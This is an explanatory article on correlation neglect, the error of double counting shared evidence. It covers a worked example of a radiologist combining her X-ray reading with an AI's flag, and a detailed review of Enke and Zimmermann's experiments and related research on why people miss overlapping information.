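# Correlation neglect in the use of AI advice

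## What correlation neglect is, with a worked example

Correlation neglect is the error of treating sources of information as independent when they rest partly on the same evidence, as they often do. Someone who makes this error with two sources counts the shared evidence twice. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, give the example of news outlets that draw on one press agency. Someone who reads a story in four newspapers may feel much surer of it than someone who reads it in one, although all four versions may come from a single agency report.

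Advice from an artificial intelligence (AI) system can mislead in the same way. Suppose a radiologist forms an opinion from a chest X-ray, and a program then estimates the probability of disease from the same image. If the two agree, the program seems to confirm the radiologist's opinion. Whether it does depends on how much of its output comes from features the radiologist had already noticed. Enke and Zimmermann measured correlation neglect in the laboratory, and *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports it among professional radiologists who were shown an AI's predictions.

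### Odds and likelihood ratios

A signal is any piece of information that bears on an unknown fact. Suppose a patient may have a certain lung disease, and the doctor sees an opacity on the X-ray, a pale patch where healthy lung would look dark. The opacity is a signal, but it doesn't settle the diagnosis. Fluid, pus and blood can each produce one, as Agarwal and colleagues point out, and the doctor may need the patient's history to tell them apart.

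How far the opacity should move the doctor's opinion depends on two numbers. One is the prior, the probability of disease before she looks at the image. Suppose that 10% of the patients who come for this X-ray have the disease. The other is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the signal is if the disease is present than if it is absent. Suppose an opacity appears in 60% of patients with the disease and in 10% of patients without it. The likelihood ratio is then 6. (All the figures in this example are hypothetical.)

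The arithmetic is easiest in odds, the probability of disease divided by the probability of its absence. A prior of 10% is odds of 1:9. To apply Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, we multiply the prior odds by the likelihood ratio of 6. This gives odds of 6:9, or a probability of 40%. Counting patients gives the same answer. Of 1,000 patients, 100 have the disease and 900 do not. An opacity appears in 60 of the first group and 90 of the second, so 60 of the 150 patients with an opacity have the disease.

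Researchers usually take the logarithm of the odds, because this turns multiplication into addition. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which the log odds after the evidence equal the prior log odds plus the log of the likelihood ratio. Zero on this scale means even odds. With natural logarithms, the doctor starts at −2.20, the opacity adds 1.79, and she ends at −0.41, which is 40% again.

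### The same opacity, counted twice

Now an AI flags the X-ray. It flags 60% of patients who have the disease and 10% of those who do not, so its likelihood ratio is also 6. The doctor multiplies her odds by 6 again, from 6:9 to 36:9, or 4:1, and is now 80% sure.

For her 80% to be right, the AI would have to flag 36 of the 60 ill patients and 9 of the 90 healthy patients among the 150 with an opacity, because 36 out of 45 is 80%. Those are the same rates at which it flags ill and healthy patients in general, 60% and 10%. Statisticians call this conditional independence: once the true state is known, one signal gives no further information about the other. Two good signals will often agree simply because both track the disease, and that agreement is harmless. The trouble comes from agreement beyond that, and Enke and Zimmermann likewise use "correlation" to mean correlation given the true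 state.

Suppose instead that the AI responds only to the opacity. It then flags the same 150 patients in whom the doctor had already seen one. Sixty of them are ill, as before, so the probability of illness is still 40%. Once the doctor has seen the opacity, the flag is certain whether or not the patient is ill, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and it adds zero to the log odds. The AI's ratio of 6 is correct for someone who has not looked at the X-ray.

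This problem is familiar in diagnostic and forensic testing. According to *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*, two tests can reasonably be treated as independent only if they rely on different biology, as when one inspects tissue and the other detects genetic material. *Honey authenticity*, a paper on how laboratories should report tests for adulterated honey, gives a cautious rule of thumb. Three independent findings with a ratio of 5 each multiply to 125, but if two findings are strongly correlated, the analyst should count only one of them. This rule would keep the doctor from reaching her mistaken 80%, but she would also lose whatever information the AI did add.

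An AI's advice can add a great deal. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one patient in a thousand, where the doctor and the AI each catch 70% of cases and each raise a false alarm in 1% of healthy patients. If one of them flags a patient, the probability that the patient has the disease is 6.5%. If both do and their flags are conditionally independent, it rises to 83.1%. But if the AI mainly summarises the X-ray that the doctor has already read, its flag adds almost nothing to hers, and the probability stays close to 6.5%. The doctor sees two positive flags in both cases.

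### Partial overlap

Most cases will fall somewhere between full repetition and full independence. Kong and colleagues treat the evidence on a question as a pool of separate cues. The person has some of these cues and the AI has some. They measure overlap as the share of the AI's cues that the person already has, so if she has half of them, the overlap is 0.5.

In the example, suppose that among patients with an opacity, the AI flags 54 of the 60 who are ill and 54 of the 90 who are healthy. The rates are 90% and 60%, so for this doctor the flag has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Her odds of illness should go from 6:9 to 9:9, which is a probability of 50%. The flag is evidence of illness, but much weaker evidence than the AI's own record would suggest.

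This AI can still have a ratio of 6 across all 1,000 patients if it also flags 6 ill and 36 healthy people among those in whom the doctor saw no opacity. That brings its totals to 60 of 100 ill people and 90 of 900 healthy people. Its hit rate and false-alarm rate are then the same as those of the independent AI and the AI that merely repeats the opacity, so testing each AI on its own would not distinguish them. Their advice still differs in value to a particular person, depending on what that person already knows, which is why Amin and colleagues warn against judging an assistant by its standalone accuracy.

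### From a wrong belief to a wrong decision

A doctor's overconfidence can harm a patient when she decides whether to treat. That decision depends on how harmful each of the two possible mistakes would be. In the model of Agarwal and colleagues, the doctor treats when the odds of disease exceed the harm of a needless treatment divided by the harm of a missed case. Suppose the treatment is dangerous, and giving it to a healthy patient is one and a half times as bad as withholding it from a sick one. The threshold is then odds of 1.5:1, or a probability of 60%.

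The doctor does not treat at 40%, or at 50% if the AI has added its ratio of 1.5. She treats only at 80%, and in both cases she reaches that figure only by counting the opacity twice.

Double counting leads to a wrong decision when the threshold for acting lies between the correct belief and the inflated one. With another threshold, the same error might do no harm. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the median radiologist in their experiment treated a false positive as half as bad as a false negative, which puts the threshold for recommending treatment or follow-up at one third. A doctor who weighs errors this way would already act at 40%, so mistakenly believing 80% would not change her decision.

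### Wrong weight and neglected overlap

It is tempting to describe the doctor as someone who trusted the AI too much. That is a different error. Agarwal and colleagues separate the two with an equation, which in simplified notation reads:

log odds after the AI's signal = *d* × (log odds from the person's own signal) + *b* × (log likelihood ratio of the AI's signal)

A person who reasons correctly reaches the Bayesian benchmark by setting *b* and *d* both to 1 and using the likelihood ratio of the AI's signal given what she already knows. Automation bias means that *b* is larger than *d*, so she gives the AI's signal too much weight relative to her own. Automation neglect means that *b* is smaller than *d*, so she gives it too little. Correlation neglect can leave both weights at 1. The mistake is in the quantity that *b* multiplies, because she uses the ratio of 6 that the flag would have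 for someone who knew nothing about the case. Agarwal and colleagues use a broader term, signal dependence neglect, for ignoring any form of dependence between the two signals. Ignoring simple overlap makes people react too strongly, while ignoring other forms of dependence can make them update too little or even in the wrong direction.

Giving the AI the wrong weight and ignoring the overlap are different errors. When the AI adds a ratio of 1.5, the right answer is 50%. A doctor who allows for the overlap but gives the AI double weight squares the ratio and arrives at 60%. With half weight, she arrives at 45%. With the correct weight but no allowance for the overlap, she arrives at 80%. If the AI only repeats the opacity, it adds a ratio of 1. The log of 1 is zero, so a doctor who allows for the overlap stays at 40% whatever weight she gives the AI.

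The errors can also occur together. A doctor who mistakes the flag for fresh evidence, but gives it only half its supposed weight, multiplies her odds by the square root of 6, about 2.45, and ends at 62%. She would seem sceptical, because she raised her estimate much less than the AI's record seemed to justify, but she still raised it too far and still decides to treat.

Kong and colleagues make the same separation in their model, with one parameter for awareness of the overlap, which is a belief, and another for trust, which is a discount on whatever the AI contributes. The difference shows in how a person responds to AIs whose evidence overlaps with hers to different degrees. If her evidence and the AI's are equally strong, the correct weight on the AI's evidence is 1 when nothing overlaps and falls toward one half as the overlap becomes complete, because each source then gets half the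 credit for a single piece of evidence. Someone who neglects correlation uses the same weight regardless of the overlap. Telling her to trust AI less would make her more accurate when the AI repeats what she knows, but less accurate when it has something new.

### Why free information cannot hurt a correct reasoner

If the doctor does worse with the AI than without it, she has combined the two signals incorrectly. This follows from the statistician I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that a person who maximises expected utility and updates correctly never expects to lose by making a free observation before she chooses. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) sets out the proof and traces earlier versions to Frank Ramsey, Janina Hosiasson and Leonard Savage.

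The reasoning is short. Without the observation she must pick one act to cover every possible result. With it she can pick an act for each result separately, and nothing stops her from picking the same one every time. If *f(j, k)* is what act *j* contributes to expected utility when the observation has result *k*, then

Σₖ maxⱼ *f(j, k)* ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ *f(j, k)*

The left side is the best she can do after looking, and the right side is the best she can do without looking. They are equal when the same act is best whatever she observes.

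The 150 patients with an opacity illustrate both the guarantee and its failure. Suppose each missed case counts as a loss of 1 and each needless treatment as a loss of 1.5. Without an AI, the doctor treats none of these patients and misses 60 cases, for a total loss of 60.

| What the AI's flag rests on | Flagged: ill / healthy | Right probability after a flag | Loss if she allows for overlap | Loss if she neglects it |
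|---|---|---|---|---|
| The opacity alone | 60 / 90 | 40% | 60 | 135 |
| Partly new evidence (ratio 1.5) | 54 / 54 | 50% | 60 | 87 |
| Independent evidence | 36 / 9 | 80% | 37.5 | 37.5 |

The correct reasoner's loss never exceeds 60, and it is lower when the AI can change her decision. The doctor who neglects overlap treats every patient the AI flags. She does as well as the correct reasoner when the evidence is independent. Her loss rises from 60 to 87 when the evidence is only partly new, and to 135 when the AI merely repeats the opacity.

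*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists the theorem's conditions. The one most likely to fail in practice is that the person's acts must not change the probabilities of the states she is uncertain about. This condition can fail in games against an opponent, but it holds for a diagnosis, which does not change what was in the lung when the X-ray was taken. She must also be able to ignore what she learns. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) restates that free information can do harm when the agent has to act on it, so a hospital that required its doctors to follow every flag would lose the theorem's guarantee. The guarantee also applies only to expected results. A correct reasoner will sometimes follow good evidence to a bad result, so one misdiagnosed patient does not show that the reasoning was wrong, but a loss that persists across many cases is evidence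 of an error.

We cannot tell from a loss alone which error the person made. Automation neglect cannot cause a loss by itself, at least when the person gives her own signal its proper weight. Agarwal and colleagues show that such a person moves in the right direction but not far enough, so whenever the AI changes her decision, it changes it to the one a correct reasoner would have made. Automation bias and neglected overlap can each cause a loss. The absence of a loss doesn't prove good reasoning either, since the doctor who trusts the AI too little may gain from it but miss most of its value.

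A doctor can make this error without getting the arithmetic wrong. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether their radiologists updated incorrectly or updated correctly from a wrong idea of how the AI's predictions relate to their own. A doctor who believed the AI had used blood tests, when it had only the X-ray, could apply Bayes' rule correctly and still arrive at 80%.

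## How Enke and Zimmermann measured the error

It is hard to prove outside the laboratory that someone has neglected an overlap. A radiologist who becomes very sure after seeing an AI's flag may have counted the opacity twice, or she may have had good reason to think the AI knew more than she did. Enke and Zimmermann avoided this problem by creating the overlap themselves and explaining it to their participants. They gave two groups the same information in different forms, so any systematic difference between the groups' answers had to come from the form.

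### Two groups with the same information

The participants, mostly students at the University of Bonn, had to guess how many items an imaginary container held. Four computers, A to D, each produced an estimate. The estimates were equally reliable, right on average and independent of each other given the true number. Their standard deviation was about half the true number.

The Uncorrelated group saw the four estimates directly. The Correlated group saw computer A's estimate and three averages: A with B, A with C, and A with D. Computer A is like the press agency, and the averages are like newspapers that each combine the agency's report with some of their own reporting.

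The Correlated group had the same information as the Uncorrelated group, because anyone who knows A's estimate and the average of A and B can recover B's estimate by doubling the average and subtracting A's. Enke and Zimmermann described the process in the instructions, with a diagram and an example. Participants had to answer every control question correctly before they could start, and some questions required them to calculate the averages from given estimates. Computers did the averaging, so participants did not have to wonder whether whoever passed on the numbers had reasoned well.

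Each participant completed ten tasks, with up to five minutes for each and no feedback in between. One randomly chosen task determined the payment. An exact answer earned 10 euros, and the amount fell with the square of the percentage error, reaching zero at 25%. Everyone also received 6 euros for turning up. The baseline experiment had 94 participants, half in each group, and another 94 did the same tasks for three times the money.

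### One task in numbers

In one task the computers' estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0. The Uncorrelated group saw these four numbers, while the Correlated group saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6.

The correct belief for both groups is the mean of the four original estimates, 7.75, assuming that participants had no opinion of their own about the container. Enke and Zimmermann gave them no grounds for one. A person in the Correlated group who averages the four numbers on the screen gets 9.88. Three of those numbers are above 10, but only one of the original estimates is.

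The two answers differ in how much weight they give to computer A. The correct mean gives each estimate a weight of 1/4. The naive average includes A's estimate once in full and three more times at half strength, so A gets a weight of 5/8, two and a half times what it should be, and the others get 1/8 each.

Many people may fall between these two answers, so Enke and Zimmermann use a formula with a sliding scale:

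belief = correct mean + (3/8) × χ × (A's estimate − mean of the other three estimates)

The naivety parameter χ (the Greek letter chi) is 0 for someone who fully removes the overlap and 1 for someone who treats each average as another computer's own estimate. The 3/8 comes from the averaging. A fully naive person takes B's estimate to be halfway between B's and A's actual estimates, and a partly naive person moves it a fraction χ/2 of the way towards A's. The same error affects three of the four computers, so the overall mean moves towards A's estimate by three quarters of χ/2, or 3χ/8, times the gap between A's estimate and the mean of the other three.

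In this task the other three estimates average 6.33, and A's is 5.67 higher. Adding three eighths of that difference, 2.125, to 7.75 gives the fully naive belief, 9.875. The median answer was 8 in the Uncorrelated group and 9.1 in the Correlated group, and an answer of 9.1 corresponds to a χ of 0.64.

The true number was 10, so the naive answer was almost exactly right and the correct belief was more than a fifth too low. The naive answer was closer by luck, because it gave little weight to D's estimate of 0, which was far off. The fully naive belief was closer to the truth than the correct belief in four of the ten tasks, which is one reason Enke and Zimmermann doubt that feedback would have taught participants much. They judged each answer against the best use of the information available, not against the true number.

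### What the participants answered

The pattern was similar in the other tasks. The medians below combine the baseline experiment with the version that had triple stakes.

| True number | A's estimate | Correct belief | Fully naive belief | Median answer, Uncorrelated | Median answer, Correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 | 7.75 | 9.88 | 8 | 9.1 |
| 88 | 122 | 71.25 | 96.63 | 71.25 | 87.5 |
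| 250 | 179 | 260 | 219 | 260 | 250 |
| 732 | 565 | 853 | 709 | 850 | 752 |
| 1,000 | 1,110 | 975 | 1,042 | 999 | 1,030 |
| 4,698 | 1,608 | 4,810 | 3,209 | 4,810 | 4,505 |
| 7,338 | 9,950 | 8,605 | 9,277 | 9,000 | 9,153 |
| 10,000 | 2,543 | 7,232 | 4,888 | 7,232 | 6,200 |
| 23,112 | 15,160 | 26,331 | 20,746 | 25,000 | 21,506 |
| 46,422 | 12,340 | 38,911 | 25,625 | 38,886 | 30,277 |

In all ten tasks, the Correlated group's median lies between the correct belief and the fully naive one. The groups differ by a statistically significant amount in nine of the tasks. The exception is the task with a true number of 7,338, where the Uncorrelated group also guessed too high, which left little room for a difference.

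Enke and Zimmermann measured each person's error by solving the formula for χ in each of the ten answers and taking the median. In their appendix, the typical participant in the baseline experiment has a χ of 0.68 in the Correlated group and 0.05 in the Uncorrelated group. Tripling the stakes lowered these values only slightly, to 0.65 and 0.02.

Few people were near 0.68. The distribution in the Correlated group has one peak near 0 and another near 1, so some participants removed the overlap and others ignored it almost completely. The split looks less clear in an appendix, where Enke and Zimmermann sort participants into types, each with its own χ and its own amount of random error. With two types, about 17% of the Correlated group have a χ of 0.06, and the other 83% have a χ of 0.79. But answers within the larger type vary widely, with a standard deviation of 1.21 on a scale where the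 distance from correct to fully naive is 1. So the smaller type reasoned well and consistently, while the larger type leaned strongly towards full neglect, though many of its members can't have been following one fixed rule.

This scatter probably also lowered earnings. Participants in the baseline Correlated group earned about 2.70 euros less than those in the Uncorrelated group, almost half of the average variable payment of 5.60 euros. Systematic double counting explains only about 50 cents of that gap. Under the payment formula, someone who gave the correct belief in every task would have earned 5.92 euros on average, and someone who gave the fully naive belief every time would have earned 5.39. Much of the rest probably comes from the scatter produced by other mistakes people made with overlapping information, since answers varied significantly more in the Correlated group in eight of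 the ten tasks. Some may also come from which task the random draw selected.

### Right on average, but too variable

Correlation neglect did not make participants' estimates too high or too low in general. Each computer's estimate is right on average, so any weighted average of the four is too, provided the weights add up to 1, as the naive weights of 5/8, 1/8, 1/8 and 1/8 do. A naive person guesses too high when A's estimate is high and too low when it is low, but over many tasks these errors cancel out.

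Her guesses still swing too far. The mean of four independent estimates has a quarter of the variance of a single estimate. With the naive weights the fraction is

(5/8)² + 3 × (1/8)² = 28/64 = 7/16

This is 75% more variance than necessary. For other values of χ, the expected squared error is 1 + 0.75χ² times the minimum, so a person with a χ of 0.68 has an expected squared error about 35% above the minimum. Checking whether people guess too high or too low overall would miss this error completely, so one has to compare each guess with the information behind it.

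Enke and Zimmermann asked participants for a best estimate but not how sure they were. By their formula, the error disappears when A's estimate equals the mean of the others, because it then makes no difference how often A counts. In the example of the doctor and the AI, however, the doctor goes wrong when her reading and the AI's flag agree. In both cases people give shared evidence too much weight, but the result is a wrong estimate in the container task and false confidence in the diagnosis. According to Enke and Zimmermann, psychologists had studied confidence before, but without paying participants for accuracy or telling them exactly how the sources were related.

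### How stable the size of the error is

Enke and Zimmermann repeated the experiment in other forms and found a smaller error. In one rerun of the Correlated condition, 46 participants could read the instructions for as long as they liked, and their median χ was 0.24. Another 96 people did a version with a different payment rule and no container. The median was 0.39 when the messages overlapped and 0.00 when they did not, and the groups differed significantly in seven of ten tasks. The size of the error also depends on how complex the task is and whether people pay attention to the overlap. The figure of 0.68 therefore describes one experiment and should not be used as a general estimate of how much people double count.

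In the version without the container, participants also learned the prior, which is how likely different true numbers were before any signal arrived. The prior carried as much weight as one extra signal of zero, so the correct estimate was the sum of the four signals divided by five. Even the people who saw independent signals mostly divided by four, as if they had no prior. The comparison still isolates the effect of overlap, because both groups had the same prior and only one had overlapping messages.

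### A newspaper forecast and an asset market

In a more natural setting, Enke and Zimmermann asked 151 people to predict Germany's economic growth for 2012 from real newspaper articles. Some participants read only about a joint forecast of 0.9% by several research institutes. Others also read about an earlier forecast of 1.3% by one institute, which contributed to the joint forecast a month later. The article on the joint forecast named every contributor, so an attentive reader could see the overlap.

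The median prediction was 0.82% among participants who read one article and 1.1% among those who read both, which is exactly halfway between the two published forecasts. This task resembles the use of AI advice more closely than the container task does, because nobody explained the overlap. It is also weaker evidence, because a reader might reasonably suspect that the joint forecast had not taken proper account of the institute's view. Enke and Zimmermann asked 56 participants about this, and only seven had that suspicion. The difference between the groups remained among the 23 who explicitly ruled it out.

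Enke and Zimmermann used an experimental market to test whether the error survives when people can learn from each other and lose money. They put 288 participants into groups of four buyers and four sellers, who traded an asset worth the true number in each task. Before trading, participants received the same signals as in the main experiment. After every round, they learned the true value and their own profit or loss.

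Prices moved in the direction correlation neglect predicts. In the task with a true number of 46,422, the median price was 41,000 in markets with independent signals and 35,000 in markets with overlapping ones. The difference was significant at the 5% level in seven of the ten rounds and nearly significant in two more. Prices still differed in the final round. Traders with a higher χ tended to hold more of the asset when it was overpriced and less when it was underpriced, and they earned less as a result.

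About half of the traders in the overlapping markets had a χ close to zero, but the rules made it difficult for them to correct the prices, because each participant could only buy or only sell, and in small quantities. These traders were also cautious, holding on average fewer than half of the 16 units in their market when the asset was underpriced. A market with fewer restrictions might have done better, so the result is better evidence on whether individuals learn than on whether markets in general correct the error.

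### Tests by other researchers

Enke and Zimmermann's messages overlapped heavily. Hossain and Okui (2019), in *Belief Formation Under Signal Correlation*, varied the amount of overlap and found that people do not always give related signals too much weight. Their 172 participants, in Amsterdam and Toronto, predicted the earnings of fictitious companies from the forecasts of ten analysts, who were split into two groups. In three of the five versions of the experiment, group A's forecasts had independent errors with a variance of 500. Group B's forecasts were more precise, with a variance of 265, but their errors could share a component.

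With three forecasts from group A and seven from group B, the correct weight on group B's average was 0.40 when the common component made up 250 of group B's variance of 265. Participants gave it 0.50, which was too much, as correlation neglect predicts. When the common component was only 15, the correct weight was 0.77, but participants gave it 0.64. They also gave group B too little weight when its errors were fully independent.

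Hossain and Okui explain this with two errors that have opposite effects. Participants ignored most of the overlap within group B, which led them to give the group more weight, but they also underrated how much more precise its forecasts were, which led them to give it less. Correlation neglect has the larger effect when the overlap is large, and the mistake about precision has the larger effect when it is small. In the best-fitting model, participants treated only about 15% of the common component as common. *Belief formation under signal correlation* (Hossain and Okui, 2024), the published version with additional experiments, reports that a majority of participants combined correlation neglect with a mistake about variance.

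A person can therefore neglect overlap and still give a source too little weight. Because of this interaction, a χ somewhat below 1 does not have to mean that a person was partly aware of the overlap. An average of two estimates has half the variance of a single estimate. Someone in the container task who knew this, but took all four messages to be independent, would give each average twice the weight of A's estimate. Her answer would be 9.57 instead of 9.88, which the formula converts to a χ of 0.86, even though she ignored the overlap completely.

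Investment decisions give more indirect evidence. In *Correlation Neglect in Portfolio Choice*, Eyster and Weizsäcker (2016) gave people pairs of problems in which the same returns were attainable but the correlation between the assets differed. For example, suppose an investor can buy shares X and Y in one problem, and share X and a fund made up of half X and half Y in the other. If she can also sell X short, every combination of X and Y is available in both problems, so she should choose the same holdings in each. But if she splits her money equally between the two assets each time, she has half of it in X in the first problem and three quarters in the second. Participants behaved very differently across such pairs, partly because of correlation neglect and partly because of a habit of dividing money equally. The two are hard to separate from choices alone.

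Correlation neglect also depends on how the information is presented. *How to Alleviate Correlation Neglect in Investment Decisions* (2023) found that people ignored the correlation between two assets when they read a description of the joint probabilities, but responded to it when they could draw sample returns.

### Professionals and old news

Students might make this error more often than people who handle information for a living, but there is some evidence that experience does not remove it. Hossain and Okui quote the statistician Andrew Gelman, who admitted on his blog that he had ignored the correlation between early-voting tallies when he updated a forecast of the 2016 US presidential election.

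Fedyk and Hodson (2019), in *When Can the Market Identify Old News?*, tested 41 finance professionals, many of them from large banks and investment firms. Participants rated the novelty of each headline in a stream on a seven-point scale. Some headlines about a fictitious company were new, some repeated a single earlier headline, and some combined facts from several earlier ones. For example, after separate headlines about a company's good quarterly results and its struggling design business, participants might see one that mentioned both. The repeated and combined headlines contained the same share of old words, 81.1%.

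The professionals' average novelty rating was 4.52 for new headlines, 3.03 for combined ones and 2.61 for repeated ones. Of the 41 professionals, 72% rated the combined headlines as newer than the repeated ones, and 19% did the opposite. The effect is modest, since the professionals still rated combined headlines much closer to repeated ones than to new ones. The experiment also measured ratings of novelty, not beliefs about a company's value, so it cannot show that anyone counted a fact twice.

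Market prices suggest that some investors mistook recombined old news for new information. Fedyk and Hodson examined 17 million articles from the Bloomberg terminal, a news and data service for finance professionals. When 10% of a company's news shifted from plain repeats of old articles to recombinations of them, its share price moved by an additional 0.13 percentage points on the next trading day, and these larger moves were more likely to reverse within a week. If the recombined articles had helped investors to understand old facts better, there would be no reason for the price to go back. The published version, *When can the market identify old news?* (Fedyk and Hodson, 2023), reports the same pattern. *All the News That's Fit to Reprint* (Tetlock, 2011) had earlier found that share prices react less to stale news than to fresh news, but that the reaction to stale news tends to reverse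 in the following week. It also found that individual investors traded more aggressively when the news was stale.

### Less consistent results from social learning

The evidence is more divided on social learning, where people draw conclusions from what others say or do. What these others say or do often overlaps because they have observed each other. Someone reasoning correctly sometimes has to move against the majority to remove the information its members share, just as the correct answer in the container task was 7.75 when three of the four messages were above 10.

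Enke and Zimmermann list several experiments in which people's behaviour in such settings fits correlation neglect, including those of Brandts and colleagues (2015), Chandrasekhar and colleagues (2016) and Grimm and Mengel (2016). They also name three that fit it less well, by Weizsäcker (2010), Corazzini and colleagues (2012) and Möbius and colleagues (2013). Weizsäcker later found correlation neglect in portfolio choices, so the researchers don't split neatly into those who believe in the error and those who doubt it.

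Participants in social-learning experiments may have to judge whether other people reason well, follow several rounds of communication and guess where second-hand information came from, as well as correct for overlap. Someone who gives other people's opinions little weight because she distrusts their reasoning can look as if she had corrected for the overlap. Enke and Zimmermann avoided these complications by using computers and telling participants how every number was produced. This makes their evidence for the error clearer but their setting less typical. A doctor who consults an AI is in some ways closer to the participants in the social-learning experiments, because she usually has to guess which of her own evidence the AI has already used.

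## Why people miss the overlap

Enke and Zimmermann divided the container task into three steps to find out why so many participants double counted an overlap that the instructions had explained. First, a participant has to notice that averaging the numbers on the screen counts computer A's estimate several times. Second, she has to see that she can avoid this by recovering the four original estimates and averaging those. Third, she has to be willing and able to do the arithmetic.

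Failing at any of these steps may produce the same wrong answer, so the original experiment can't show which step a person failed. The difference matters because help with arithmetic is useful to someone who can't do the calculation, but someone who hasn't noticed the overlap would only calculate more exactly from a wrong picture of her evidence. Enke and Zimmermann classify noticing the problem and seeing the remedy as conceptual difficulties, and they designed further versions of the task to separate these from the mathematical one.

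### Fewer messages, then more

The simplest version had only two computers, A and B. One group of 47 participants saw both estimates, and another group of 47 saw A's estimate and the average of the two. Correlation neglect disappeared, with a median naivety parameter χ of 0.01 for independent messages and 0.00 for overlapping ones. The average χ was 0.14 lower in the overlapping group, a difference that could easily be chance. In the original experiment, the overlapping group's average was 0.38 higher.

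This version is almost too easy to be a useful test. Suppose A's estimate is 12 and B's is 9. The participant sees 12 and 10.5, which is the average of the two estimates and the correct answer. As Enke and Zimmermann acknowledge, she doesn't need to calculate anything. She might copy the second number because two computers seem more reliable than one, without thinking about double counting. A fully naive participant would average the two messages and answer 11.25, so the result does show that people don't automatically average whatever they see. But it provides little evidence about whether they could correct for an overlap if they had to do it themselves.

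The simple version also reduced both the number of messages and the amount of arithmetic. To separate the two effects, Enke and Zimmermann kept the two computers but sent four messages in their Many Stimuli treatment. Participants saw A's estimate twice, the average of A and B, and a mixture of three quarters A and one quarter B. With estimates of 12 and 9, the screen would show 12, 12, 10.5 and 11.25. The correct answer is still 10.5 and still appears on the screen, but the four messages average 11.44.

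The average χ among the 47 participants was 0.34 higher than with two overlapping messages, and the median rose from 0.00 to 0.25. The problem required no more arithmetic than before, so the extra error must have come from participants' difficulty in seeing which message mattered and why.

Heavier repetition of A's estimate probably does not explain the result with four messages. It would magnify an existing error, but with two messages there was almost no average error to magnify. The number of messages may not be the only cause, however, because a mixture of three quarters and one quarter is also harder to grasp than a plain average.

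### Drawing attention to the overlap

Enke and Zimmermann then used the four computers again and tried to make the overlap more noticeable without making the arithmetic easier. In the Alternating treatment, 47 participants learned about both set-ups, one with independent messages and one with overlapping messages. They did five tasks of each kind and were told before each task which kind it was. The instructions told them to pay special attention to this, and the control questions covered both set-ups.

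In the tasks with overlapping messages, the average χ was 0.29, compared with 0.54 among people who had seen only that set-up. People who saw only independent messages in the original experiment averaged 0.24, because a few large mistakes pull the average up even when there is no overlap to neglect. Comparing the two set-ups therefore removed most of the error that overlap had caused.

A written hint worked about as well. Enke and Zimmermann gave 46 people the original overlapping task with an extra paragraph, which also appeared on the screen during each task. It urged them to "think carefully about what the intermediaries do" (the intermediaries are the computers that calculated the averages) and about what that implied for the numbers the computers reported. It did not explain how to find the answer. Another 47 people, in a treatment called Math, were told to try to work out the average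 of the computers' original estimates, so they had the method and only needed to do the arithmetic.

| Version | What participants saw | Median χ | Average χ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, overlapping messages | Four computers, four messages | 0.68 (0.65 with triple stakes) | 0.38 higher than with independent messages |
| Low complexity | Two computers, two messages | 0.00 | 0.14 lower than with independent messages, not significant |
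| Many Stimuli | Two computers, four messages | 0.25 | 0.34 higher than in the low-complexity version |
| Alternating | Both original set-ups, five tasks each | 0.02 | 0.25 lower than in the original |
| Written hint | Original, plus a prompt to think about the averages | 0.09 | 0.37 lower than in the original |
| Math | Original, plus advice to recover the estimates | 0.00 | 0.29 lower than in the original |

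The medians overstate the effect of the hints. Most people in the original task were near either 0 or 1, so the median can fall a long way when only a modest share of them change their approach. The averages give a better idea of the total effect, which is still large.

### Effort and ability

When Enke and Zimmermann tripled the stakes, people spent longer on the tasks but made the same error. This suggests that participants hadn't seen the problem and decided it wasn't worth the trouble, because more money should then have helped. In the appendix, the estimated effect of the higher stakes on correlation neglect is 0.03, with a standard error of 0.13. The estimate is too imprecise to exclude an improvement of 0.2, but it does rule out that the extra money eliminated the error.

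Participants who chose to spend longer on a task had a slightly lower χ. Enke and Zimmermann calculate from this relationship that a fully naive person would need about four extra minutes per task to reach the correct answer, although people who answered roughly correctly took only 2.2 minutes on average. It may also be that people take longer because they have understood the problem and so have more calculations to do.

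Time spent on the instructions mattered even less. In the version with unlimited reading time, slower readers did not have a significantly lower χ. Enke and Zimmermann ran that version separately from the original experiment, so its low median χ may reflect differences between the participants rather than a benefit of unhurried reading.

Enke and Zimmermann found that people with higher cognitive ability neglected the overlap less. They measured ability by combining school grades with scores on ten Raven matrices, which are puzzles about completing a visual pattern. This result doesn't settle whether people had trouble noticing the overlap or doing the arithmetic to correct for it. School grades partly reflect skill in arithmetic, while Raven puzzles require someone to notice a rule that nobody has pointed out, which is closer to noticing an overlap.

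### Did people take every number at face value?

Participants were evidently willing to correct distorted numbers when they saw a reason to, which counts against the simpler explanation that they never thought about where the numbers came from and just averaged them. Enke and Zimmermann tested that explanation by distorting the messages in ways unrelated to overlap. In one treatment, 46 people saw four independent estimates, three of which the intermediaries had multiplied by 1.5. In the task with estimates of 12, 9, 10 and 0, the screen showed 12, 13.5, 15 and 0. Averaging the displayed numbers gives about 10.1. The median answer was 8.3, close to the correct 7.75, and answers did not differ significantly in any of the ten tasks from those of people who had seen the undistorted estimates.

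Another treatment combined a distortion with an overlap. The 45 participants saw A's estimate and the three usual averages, but a machine had added a known constant to each average. In the task with a true number of 88, the constant was −34 and participants saw 122, 72, 61 and 30. Their average is 71.25, which happens to be the correct belief. Someone who removes the constant but ignores the overlap would answer about 97. The median answer was 85.

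So participants seem to have corrected for the constant and then stopped, which left them further from the right answer than if they had corrected nothing. Laziness doesn't easily explain this. Enke and Zimmermann suggest that some people may have noticed the constant, dealt with it, and not looked for other problems. A doctor might do the same with an AI that she knows raises too many alarms. She could discount its flags for that reason and feel she had allowed for its faults, without asking whether it had seen the same opacity she had.

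### How strong the conceptual explanation is

Enke and Zimmermann conclude that people have much more trouble noticing the overlap and thinking it through than doing the calculations. Their best evidence is that error rose when they added messages without adding arithmetic, and fell when they drew attention to the overlap without helping with the arithmetic.

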